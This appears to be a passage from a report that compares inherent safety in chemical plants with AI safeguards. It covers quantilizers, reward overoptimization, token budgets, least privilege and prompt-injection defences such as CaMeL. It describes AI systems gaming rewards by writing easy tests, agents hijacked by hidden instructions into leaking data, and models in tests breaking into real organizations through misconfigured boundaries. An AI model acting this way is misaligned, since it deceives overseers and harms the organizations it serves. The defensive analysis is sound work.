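Narrow systems do best when their inputs and outputs keep the same form and there are many past examples to learn from. For example, in February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began routine use of a machine-learning model that only forecasts the weather, and reported that the new model beat its physics-based one on many measures. A general agent asked about next week's weather would do well to consult such a forecast instead of attempting its own.

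In mathematics, by contrast, a general model overtook specialized systems. In 2024, two specialized Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of the company's general Gemini model reached the gold standard, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so a clear standard of success is evidently not enough to keep a narrow system ahead. The problems are new each year, and solving them may take ideas from any part of mathematics.

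Belcak and colleagues left planning and unfamiliar errors to large models in their untested estimates, which fits this pattern. Before buying anything, a company can apply the same distinction by counting how many cases in a few months of past work a fixed set of outputs would have covered.

### Narrow tools with concentrated hazards

A narrow tool has fewer abilities than a general agent, but one of them may be very dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment in which they misused their own drug-discovery model. The model proposed new molecules and normally avoided those it predicted to be toxic, but the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, though the researchers did not make any of them.

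This model was too narrow to write a fraudulent letter or empty a bank account, but its narrowness did nothing to reduce the hazard that mattered. A system has to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, so the ability that made the model useful also made it dangerous, as flammability does for gasoline. A specialized scientific model has this kind of ability in a more concentrated form than a general model does.

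Specialized models in biology have become more capable since then. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Such viruses might treat infections that resist antibiotics. Developers can leave more dangerous viruses out of the training data, but Maiwald and colleagues found that $80 of computing could restore what a protein model had lost. This suggests that leaving out the data offers little protection once a model is public.

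Making a substance from a design takes ingredients, equipment and skill, and a specialized model supplies none of these. A general model might supply some of the missing instruction, so connecting the two could create a hazard that neither poses alone.

The third step of the chemists' procedure is especially important when a company chooses a substitute for a general agent. Replacing a general assistant with a drug-design model removes the hazards of email and web access but may increase the hazard of toxic designs. The specialized model may also have had much less safety testing than a well-known general one. In that case, a lack of reported problems would not show that the model is safe, just as missing toxicity data does not show that a chemical is safe.

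### The four-part test for fixed and open-ended tasks

Sorting invoices is a task with a fixed function. The hazard is that the system takes a harmful action, and the quantity of hazard is the number of different actions it can take. A classifier with twelve outputs cuts that number from an enormous one to twelve and still sorts the invoices. Its design also meets the third condition, because even if every safeguard fails and a fraudster completely controls the classifier's answer, the result is a wrong category. Changing the settings can't make the classifier send an email, which would take a different system. Replacing a general agent with this classifier is therefore comparable to substitution, provided that no payment follows automatically from the category.

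This holds less well for a language model that the company has only instructed to reply with a category. Such a model can still write anything, and a new instruction, perhaps hidden in an invoice, can undo the restriction. Software that discards every reply outside the twelve categories would protect the company, but someone could remove that filter.

The company can't list in advance every action that settling a supplier dispute might require, so a tool with a short list of outputs couldn't do the job and would fail the second condition. A set of narrow tools under a coordinating model could do it, but only because together they form an agent.

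Karnofsky's tool can help with open-ended work because it leaves the action to a person. This reduces the number of actions that nobody has approved. But if the person approves a bad plan, the harm is as great as if an agent had carried it out, and a developer can remove the approval step by changing one line of code. By the test, the tool is substitution in name only, although a recommendation that someone reads carefully is a good procedural safeguard.

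How well Scientist AI fits Kletz's idea of inherently safer design depends on the hazard. If the hazard is that the model has hidden goals, a designer could reduce how much training rewards the model for the consequences of its answers, and only retraining could reverse this. The comparison holds in part, because there is a mathematical argument that harm would fall but no measurement of it. If the hazard is that the whole system pursues a harmful goal, the comparison holds only in wording, because a user can restore the hazard by wrapping the predictor in ordinary software.

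Most jobs contain both kinds of task. The company could let code and a classifier sort the invoices and have its staff settle the disputes. If it gives the disputes to a general agent instead, the agent will run far less often than before but will still need access to the company's email and perhaps its bank account.

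## Does running an AI slower, shorter and with less autonomy reduce the hazard?

Moderation keeps the hazardous material but uses it in a milder form or under milder conditions. The company that gives its supplier disputes to a general agent could do something similar by letting the agent run for ten minutes instead of ten hours, or by making it ask permission before it acts.

### Milder conditions in a plant

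Dilution is the simplest kind of moderation. Besides ammonia in water, Hendershot lists hydrochloric acid in place of pure hydrogen chloride, and wet benzoyl peroxide in place of dry. A diluted material usually evaporates more slowly from a spill, and some materials no longer need a pressurized tank once diluted.

Cooling works on materials that are gases at ordinary temperatures and stay liquid only under pressure. When a warm tank of such a liquid leaks, the pressure drives the liquid out, part of it boils at once, and fine droplets blow downwind with the vapour. A liquid cooled to near its boiling point leaks under little pressure and forms a pool that evaporates slowly. Hendershot estimates that a leak of monomethylamine, a toxic gas, could produce a life-threatening concentration up to 1.9 km away if it is stored at 10°C, 1.1 km at 3°C and 0.6 km at −6°C. Cooling it by 16 degrees therefore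 reduces the area within that distance about tenfold.

Dynamite moderates the hazard of nitroglycerine in a different way. Pure nitroglycerine can explode when dropped, but once absorbed in an inert solid it normally needs a detonator. It is still a powerful explosive, so absorption reduces the likelihood of an accident more than its severity. This protection can wear off, because old dynamite may sweat liquid nitroglycerine.

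Designers can also moderate the energy that goes into a process. A distillation tower boils liquid at the bottom and condenses the vapour at the top, so the pressure rises if the cooling water stops. AIChE recommends a heat source that isn't hot enough to overpressure the tower even when cooling fails. A hotter source with a control valve could also run the tower safely, but only while the valve worked.

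### When the cooling stops

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, which decompose and catch fire if they get too warm, so it kept some of them in warehouses as cold as −20°F (−29°C). In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey left at least four feet of water on the site. Arkema had backup generators, liquid nitrogen cooling and refrigerated trailers, but the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found in *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences* that the flood disabled all of them along with the main power. More than 350,000 pounds of peroxide burned over several days, 21 people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

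The low temperature had reduced the hazard only while the machinery kept running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) defines inherently safer technology as technology that "permanently eliminates or reduces hazards", and its definition includes milder process conditions. Textbooks call both dilution and refrigeration moderation, but dilution is more permanent. Diluted ammonia stays dilute in a power cut, whereas peroxide stays cold only while its refrigerator works.

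A limit in an AI system's settings is like the refrigerator. An AI counterpart of the cooler heat source would be a limit that the model or its machinery cannot exceed, whatever the settings.

### Optimization pressure and the quantilizer

In AI, the closest equivalent to temperature is optimization pressure, which is how hard a system searches for outputs that score highly on its objective. Searching harder is dangerous because the score is nearly always an imperfect proxy for what people want. A weak search finds outputs that score well and are also what people want, but as the search gets stronger, it also finds outputs that score well because of errors in the proxy.

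In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute), proposed a way to limit the pressure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, chooses an action in four steps:

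1. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation and the probability of each.
2. It ranks the actions by score.
3. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability.
4. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

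Discarding all but a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The result is attractive mainly because the bound covers even harms that nobody thought to include in the score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. Suppose there are 10,000 apples and the rotten one is the shiniest. A maximizer always takes the shiniest apple, so it always gets the rotten one, while a random choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the shiniest 100, so its chance is 1 in 100, a hundredfold increase over the random choice and the most the bound allows.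 If eating the rotten apple costs $1 million, the expected cost is $100 for the random choice, $10,000 for the quantilizer and $1 million for the maximizer.

The bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If people in the same situation do serious harm in one of every 200 decisions, a bound that allows a hundredfold increase allows serious harm in half of them. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how a designer would estimate the expected error or decide what level of risk to accept.

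The bound also applies to each decision separately, so the risk grows with repeated decisions. If the quantilizer picks 200 apples, each from a fresh heap like the first, its chance of taking at least one rotten apple is 87% (1 − 0.99^200), compared with 2% for random choices. Even in a single decision, the rotten apple is still in the heap and can be picked. The National Research Council observes that inherently safer processes can put an absolute upper bound on the worst release from a plant. The quantilizer instead limits the probability of the worst action, so in Kletz's terms it reduces the risk but leaves the hazard in place.

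### The best of n answers

Developers can apply moderate optimization pressure without a quantilizer. In a common method called best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the one that a scoring model rates highest is used. A smaller n applies less pressure. If the company's agent drafts replies to suppliers, for example, the scoring model might predict how satisfied each supplier will be. The highest-rated of four drafts will probably be clear and polite, but the highest-rated of 10,000 might promise to pay a disputed bill today.

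Researchers measure how far such a method has moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two produce the same answers with the same probabilities. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. A second measure comes from the argument behind the quantilizer. The method can use a particular answer only if that answer appears among the n drafts, and the chance of this is at most n times the chance of its appearing in one draft. The expected cost is therefore at most n times that of a single answer.

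| Number of drafts (n) | Largest possible divergence | Largest possible increase in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 times |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 10,000 times |

Best-of-100 sampling thus has the same worst-case multiplier as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 slightly more than doubles the limit on divergence but raises the limit on expected harm a hundredfold. A developer who watches only the divergence could therefore badly underestimate the risk of rare disasters.

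### Where more pressure makes things worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization pressure rises. A large "gold" scoring model stood in for human judges, who would have been too expensive to use for every answer. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's verdicts, then optimized language models to score well on the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to earn higher scores.

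The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.7 when the divergence is about 7, and by a divergence of about 55 it has fallen back to zero, where it started.

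As in many chemical processes, moderation has an optimum: reducing optimization pressure improves the answers only down to a certain point, below which they get worse. That point varies with the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model further from the original than best-of-n sampling does to reach the same stage, so a limit on divergence that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Using a larger language model hardly changed the optimum. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the optimum must depend on how many human comparisons went into the proxy, and asks how developers should set the limit for a given number. A developer with few comparisons would presumably have to stop earlier.

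The same rise and fall occurs in systems without a separate scoring model. Direct alignment algorithms train a model on human preferences without one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted them well, using GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones. Because models often learn that longer answers win, the researchers also tried correcting for length, but this did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Models with a small divergence budget relied more on simple features such as length, so low optimization pressure doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right thing.

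Gao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, subtracting a penalty for divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Limiting how far training went helped, but adding the penalty did not make training to the same distance safer.

None of this measures harm, since a low gold score means only a worse answer. Tests at low pressure may also fail to show what will happen at high pressure. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways in which pursuing a proxy goes wrong, and suggests that they tend to appear one after another as the search gets stronger. At first the search only picks up random errors in the score. Later it may disturb the link between the score and the goal, or reach extreme cases where that link no longer holds. Adversarial failures come last, when something within the search space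 deliberately exploits the proxy. A chemist who has measured how a reaction speeds up between 20°C and 40°C can estimate its speed at 60°C with some confidence, but a developer has less reason for confidence if a new kind of failure begins at a higher setting.

### A shorter planning horizon

A developer can also limit how far ahead training teaches a system to plan. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It addresses multi-step cheating, in which each step looks harmless but an early one sets up a later reward the system has not earned.

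Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action at step t credit for everything that follows:

credit = r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an approval score, a(t), for how useful the action looks to an overseer who is thinking about the future:

credit = r(t) + a(t)

The system can still take actions that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they are good. It has no incentive to set up a later payoff that the overseer did not foresee.

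In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that even wrong code could easily pass. Under MONA, the reward for passing came a step later, so the model gained nothing from writing an easy test and did not learn to do so. A similar difference appeared in a simulated loan review and a simple grid game.

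MONA does nothing to prevent cheating that takes only one step. It also gives up plans whose advantages the overseer can't recognize, which may be a large loss in a field where the system knows more than its overseers. The loss would probably be small for invoice disputes, where an experienced bookkeeper can usually tell a sensible next step from a foolish one.

### Shorter runs

The length of a run is easier to control than the pressure within it. Developers usually measure length in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token budget stops the agent at a set limit.

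The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how a model's token budget affects its progress in hacking a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In early 2026 it reported results for seven models released over 18 months. Progress rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million increased progress by up to 59%, so cutting it back to 10 million, a 90% reduction, would remove at most 37% of the progress (0.59 ÷ 1.59).

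That reduces the hazard much less than cooling monomethylamine does, and the benefit has been shrinking. With 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. In April AISI reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens. A model limited to a fixed number of tokens can therefore do more each year, as can one limited to a fixed number of parameters. These networks had no defenders to interrupt the attack, so the figures may overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company.

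Dividing the work into short runs involves a trade-off that chemical engineers also face. CCPS compares ten one-ton cylinders of a toxic gas with a single ten-ton truckload. The cylinders are safer for people several miles away because the largest possible leak is smaller, but the operators may prefer the truck because they have to connect and disconnect every cylinder. Similarly, if the company replaces one long run of its agent with ten short ones, no single run can go as far, but the agent has to pass on its notes nine times, and each time it can lose the clerk's instructions or keep a fraudster's.

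### Speed and force

Slowing an agent down mainly gives people time to notice a mistake. If a faulty agent pays one wrong invoice a second and a clerk notices after ten minutes, the company has made 600 wrong payments. At one payment a minute, it would have made ten. But if the clerk has gone home, the slower agent reaches 600 wrong payments in ten hours. The benefit depends on someone watching, so slowing the agent supports a procedural safeguard but does not replace it.

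In a robot, by contrast, speed is part of the hazard. A moving arm has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg has 5 joules at one metre per second but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed, a sixteenth as much, so its blow is softer even if no one notices that anything is wrong.

Robots that work beside people without a fence often rely on limiting the force of contact. A 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization sets contact limits for different parts of the body. When a robot presses a person against something, the limit is 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face. Pressure matters as well as force, because a robot holding a knife can cut someone even at low force.

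Under the specification, manufacturers can stay within the limits either by building a robot too weak to exceed them or by adding a control system that measures the force and stops the arm. The weak robot is like the heat source that is too cool to overpressure the tower, while the stronger robot with a control system is like the hotter source with a valve. A weak motor still limits the force of a blow if an AI model controls the arm and chooses the worst possible movement.

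### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy has no standard unit, but researchers have proposed scales for it. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington published a scale with five levels, defined by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | The user's role | An agent that handles supplier disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Drafts a paragraph when the clerk asks for one |
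| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the clerk |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the clerk for facts and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but needs the clerk's approval for payments |
| 5 | Observer | Settles disputes while the clerk watches and can stop it |

Feng and his colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capabilities. The same model could work at level 1 in one company and level 5 in another, much as two plants might use the same chemical at different temperatures. But keeping an agent at a low level depends on software that sends a question to a person and on that person answering it, so autonomy may be a weaker candidate for moderation than this comparison suggests.

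Asking for approval more often does not always make the agent safer, either. Suppose the agent handles 20 disputes a day and takes ten actions in each. A clerk who spends 20 seconds approving each action needs about 67 minutes a day. If the clerk approves only one payment per dispute, the same time allows more than three minutes for each payment. Level 4 might then be safer than a stricter arrangement that requires 200 quick approvals.

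Developers already use this kind of limit, and they see it as a sacrifice. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers. All of them worked on agents for customers or staff and had tried to reduce the risks. Each developer chose one risk, diagrammed its causes and consequences, and marked the controls the team had applied to each.

| What the developers limited | Developers who mentioned it | Example |
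|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | Fixing the steps or the format of the answer in advance |
| Complexity of the environment | 8 | Giving the agent only tools with one specific purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 | Asking the user to confirm a deletion |
| Complexity of the goal | 5 | Setting easier problems |

Three developers also stopped agents that ran for too long. Lee and colleagues conclude that companies make products more agentic, which creates new risks, and then reduce those risks by making the products less agentic. One developer replaced a keyword search with an agent to make the search more adaptable, but found that the results became harder to repeat. The developer's agent now follows a predefined workflow.

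Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". The trade-off is often easier for chemical engineers, because milder conditions can lower a plant's energy bill. Token budgets also save money, since a company pays for every token, but approval steps take up staff time.

The interviews also show that many limits are not strictly enforced. Developers often write an agent's restrictions into its instructions, and eight worried that the agent would break them. One said such constraints were "not really constraints". Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls were language models.

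Lee and colleagues studied one company and chose people who already worked on these risks, so the counts are weak evidence about developers in general. They recorded what developers did but didn't measure whether accidents became rarer. But the study is good evidence that limiting an agent often makes it less useful, which matters because the test requires the system to still do its job.

### What would undo each limit

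The six quantities do very differently on the four-part test, mostly because some cuts are much easier to undo than others.

| Quantity | Hazard | Does harm fall with it? | What undoes the cut | Comparison with moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort in use (q or n) | Errors in the score | There is a proof about expected cost, but no measurement of harm | Editing a number | Only verbal |
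| Divergence in training | Errors in the score | Only the quality of answers has been tested | Further training | Holds in part |
| Planning horizon in training | Cheating over several steps | Cheating fell in small experiments | Further training | Holds in part |
| Token budget | Long cyberattacks | Yes, but slowly | Editing a number | Holds in part |
| Force of a robot's motor | Crushing and impact | Yes | Replacing the motor | Holds |
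| Level of autonomy | Actions nobody approved | Nobody has measured it | Editing a setting | Only verbal |

The verdicts on training assume that users cannot retrain the model, and they cover only what the model learned. A developer could train a model with a short horizon and then use best-of-10,000 sampling, which would restore much of the optimization pressure without changing the model's parameters.

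A token budget reduces the hazard only for long attacks. Paying a fraudster takes one action. If the order to pay takes 500 tokens, a budget of 10 million allows 20,000 such orders, and a budget small enough to prevent the payment would also prevent the agent from reading the invoice. Limits on speed or running time also do little against a single action that is quick and irreversible.

Slow agents can also add up to a fast system. Sixty copies that each make one payment a minute together make one a second, so limiting the speed of each copy doesn't cap the total rate unless the number of copies is also limited. Temperature in a chemical plant doesn't add up this way, because sixty tanks at −6°C are no warmer than one.

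The budget would come closer to real moderation if the hardware set it. Suppose the company runs its agent on its own machine, which can handle only 50 tokens a second. The agent would need more than two days to use 10 million tokens and 23 days to use 100 million. To shorten that, someone would have to buy a faster machine or connect the agent to one elsewhere, since editing a file would not be enough.

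## Is restricting permissions moderation or an added safeguard?

A company can restrict what its agent may do without changing the agent's speed or running time. This resembles moderation because the same model works under milder conditions. It also resembles an added safeguard because the restriction can fail or change while whatever it controls stays in place.

### Least privilege

The idea of restricting permissions is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. In an airline's booking system, for example, gate staff may need to print the full passenger list, but reservation clerks do not. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage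 from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

Another of their principles is to start with no access and grant what is needed, instead of starting with full access and forbidding what is dangerous. If an administrator forgets to grant a privilege, a user soon complains, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed because everything still works normally.

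Least privilege determines how much access a program should have, but a designer can apply it in two different ways, by removing a capability or by restricting its use. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, treats an agent's capabilities as a source of risk in themselves. Capabilities here are the actions an agent can carry out on its own, such as running code or making payments. The framework lists access controls separately, as part of the system's design, where they serve to contain the damage when something fails.

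### Two mail assistants

Suppose the company gives an agent access to the mailbox where suppliers send their questions. In one design, the agent can search the mail and write drafts but has no function for sending them. A clerk reads each draft and sends it from an ordinary mail program. Koch and Wellbrock call this a "read-first" agent because it can search, compare and draft but can't write to the company's systems. In the other design, the agent has a sending function, and software blocks any message to an address that isn't on an approved list.

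Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the agent to forward confidential prices. The agent can't do this if it has no sending function. If it has one that checks recipients against a list of approved addresses, the prices could still get out because an administrator approved too many addresses or a software update added a second sending function that skips the check.

An agent can also perform an action without a dedicated function for it. If an agent has no function for sending mail, but its mail credential allows sending and another tool lets it run code, it can write its own. Ways of preventing an agent from sending mail therefore differ greatly in strength.

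| How the company prevents sending | What would let the agent send anyway |
|---|---|
| Its instructions forbid sending | A persuasive email, or a mistake by the model |
| Software checks each message against a list | A wrong entry, or a function that skips the check |
| It has no sending function, but its credential allows sending | A tool that runs code |
| It has no sending function, and its credential allows only reading | An administrator adding a function and a new credential |
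| Its machine has no outgoing connection | Someone installing a connection |

Besides email, a calendar invitation can carry text to an outsider, and so can a link in the agent's answer if someone clicks on it. A designer who wants to keep confidential data inside the company has to account for all such routes, including those not labelled as ways to send data.

### A weaker function

The company could also keep the function but make it weaker, which is the closest that permissions come to moderation. An ordinary sending function accepts any address and any text. The company could replace it with one that accepts only a supplier's number and one of five standard replies, and looks up the address itself. With 400 suppliers, the agent could then send 2,000 different messages (400 × 5), none containing confidential prices.

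Limiting the agent to a function that sends standard replies to addresses in the supplier records is closer to moderation, like diluting ammonia, than to an added safeguard, like a gas detector. Nothing has to recognize a bad message, because the function doesn't accept a new address or the agent's own words. If the agent can also edit the supplier records, it can send the standard replies anywhere, although it still can't change their wording.

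### Sandboxes and the four classes

Of the four classes of safety measure, leaving out the sending function is inherent with respect to mail. Checking each message against a list is active because software has to detect a bad address and respond. Asking a clerk to approve each message is procedural.

A sandbox is harder to classify. It is an isolated environment in which a program can use only certain files and connections. In one way it resembles a dike around a tank, which is passive and contains a spill whatever the cause. But most sandboxes are software that checks each request to open a file or connection, so they work more like active measures. They also have openings, since an agent that can't reach anything is rarely useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hidden instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible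 email.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The fraudster's email uses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. Language models receive the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and no known method reliably makes them follow only the request.

One response is to train another model to filter out hidden instructions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considers this inadequate because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If a filter catches 99% of hidden instructions and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99^100). Tests in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten defences on five models, support his view. One filter stopped every standard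 attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks adapted to it succeeded.

Another response is to assume that hidden instructions will fool the model and to design the system to limit what those instructions can make it do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that untrusted text an agent has read should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, so they describe six designs that each give up some generality.

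| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Most of the model's flexibility |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text | Hidden text can still change the content of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide this way |
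| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The reading model can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before reading any untrusted text | Hidden text can still change the data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Later steps can't refer back to the request |

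The map-reduce design suits a task such as finding this month's invoices among a company's files and emailing them to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included in the email, but it can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

These designs sacrifice little usefulness when the user's request already determines what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a mail assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. The designs sacrifice more when a user delegates the decision, for example by asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list. The agent can't plan before reading the list, and anyone who can edit the list can add to the plan. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were also the easiest to attack. Against GPT-4o-mini without defences,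 87.5% of standard attacks succeeded on these requests, compared with at most 63.9% on more specific ones.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known system that combines several of these ideas. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. It builds on a proposal that Willison made in 2023, the dual-model design in the table. Willison explains CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

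1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model.
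4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the address inherits these tags.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a short piece of code that allows or denies the action on the basis of the tags. If the address is already known and trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

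CaMeL contains both kinds of protection. It removes one path of attack by completing the program before any model reads the email, so a hidden instruction can't add a step. But the email can still make the quarantined model return the fraudster's address instead of Bob's, which was the weakness in Willison's original proposal. CaMeL leaves this path in place and guards it with tags and policies.

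Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that each policy considers one action at a time, so it can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as that the agent must close or escalate every security report before finishing. A policy also acts only when the program reaches the forbidden step, perhaps after hours of work. Their extension translates the program into a model of all its possible paths and checks those paths before anything runs. The check is deliberately cautious and may reject some safe programs.

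### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later tests have mostly confirmed the protection but found greater drawbacks. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than lighter defences. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), attacks got through when CaMeL's policies were off. With the policies on, it blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed.

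In one failure from those tests, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using any of the tools. The model had recreated the path from the file's text to tool calls that CaMeL was meant to remove, because the user's request seemed to require it.

Two other studies show how much the results depend on the type of attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions against systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each protected by CaMeL.

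| Attack | Success without CaMeL | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with normal policies | CaMeL with strict policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 49.1% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions, several agents | 12.9% | 0.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Fixing the program in advance stopped nearly all the hidden instructions but only about half of the false data. Only strict policies stopped the rest, and according to the study of false data, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

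In the remaining 0.2%, each agent's protection worked as designed, but one agent could pass untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent treated that text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues eliminated these attacks by making agents send instructions and data separately. Their result supports Dobbe's and Leveson's argument that safety is a property of whole systems, because the hazard reappeared in the connection between agents that were each protected.

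They also measured how much CaMeL reduces agents' success on 112 industrial tasks, using five models. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is probably because the privileged model has to write a program to handle data it hasn't seen, and models that program better do this more reliably. If this trend continues, removing the path will lower success rates less as models improve, but someone will still have to write and maintain the policies.

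### The Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a special interpreter, and companies have also recommended simpler rules. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent may have:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in one session, unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. An attacker who wants to steal private data needs the agent to have all three, because it has to read the hidden instruction, find the data and send it out.

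The mail assistant would normally have all three properties. The company could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it write only to trusted recipients. Any of these would satisfy the rule, but they offer different kinds of protection. An assistant with no access to private data has none to leak, whereas a fraudster who takes over a supplier's account can still reach an assistant that relies on a list of trusted senders. Meta also accepts human approval of each message, but acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

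The rule addresses only prompt injection. It allows a programming agent that reads only trusted text to have full access to a company's live systems, where the agent could still delete a database by mistake. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives companies similar advice about permissions. It warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorized to do there. It tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Such advice shows that companies take permissions seriously, but it doesn't show how many companies leave functions out instead of adding safeguards to them.

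### When the boundary is a setting

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April and ran in misconfigured environments.

A developer who tests hacking skills wants the model to attack, so the model's good behaviour can't serve as the main protection. The test's boundary has to contain the attack. If that boundary is a setting and the setting is wrong, the model can cross it without having to defeat any protection. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that a mistake that allows access can go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a test with an unintended route to the internet runs normally until the model uses that route.

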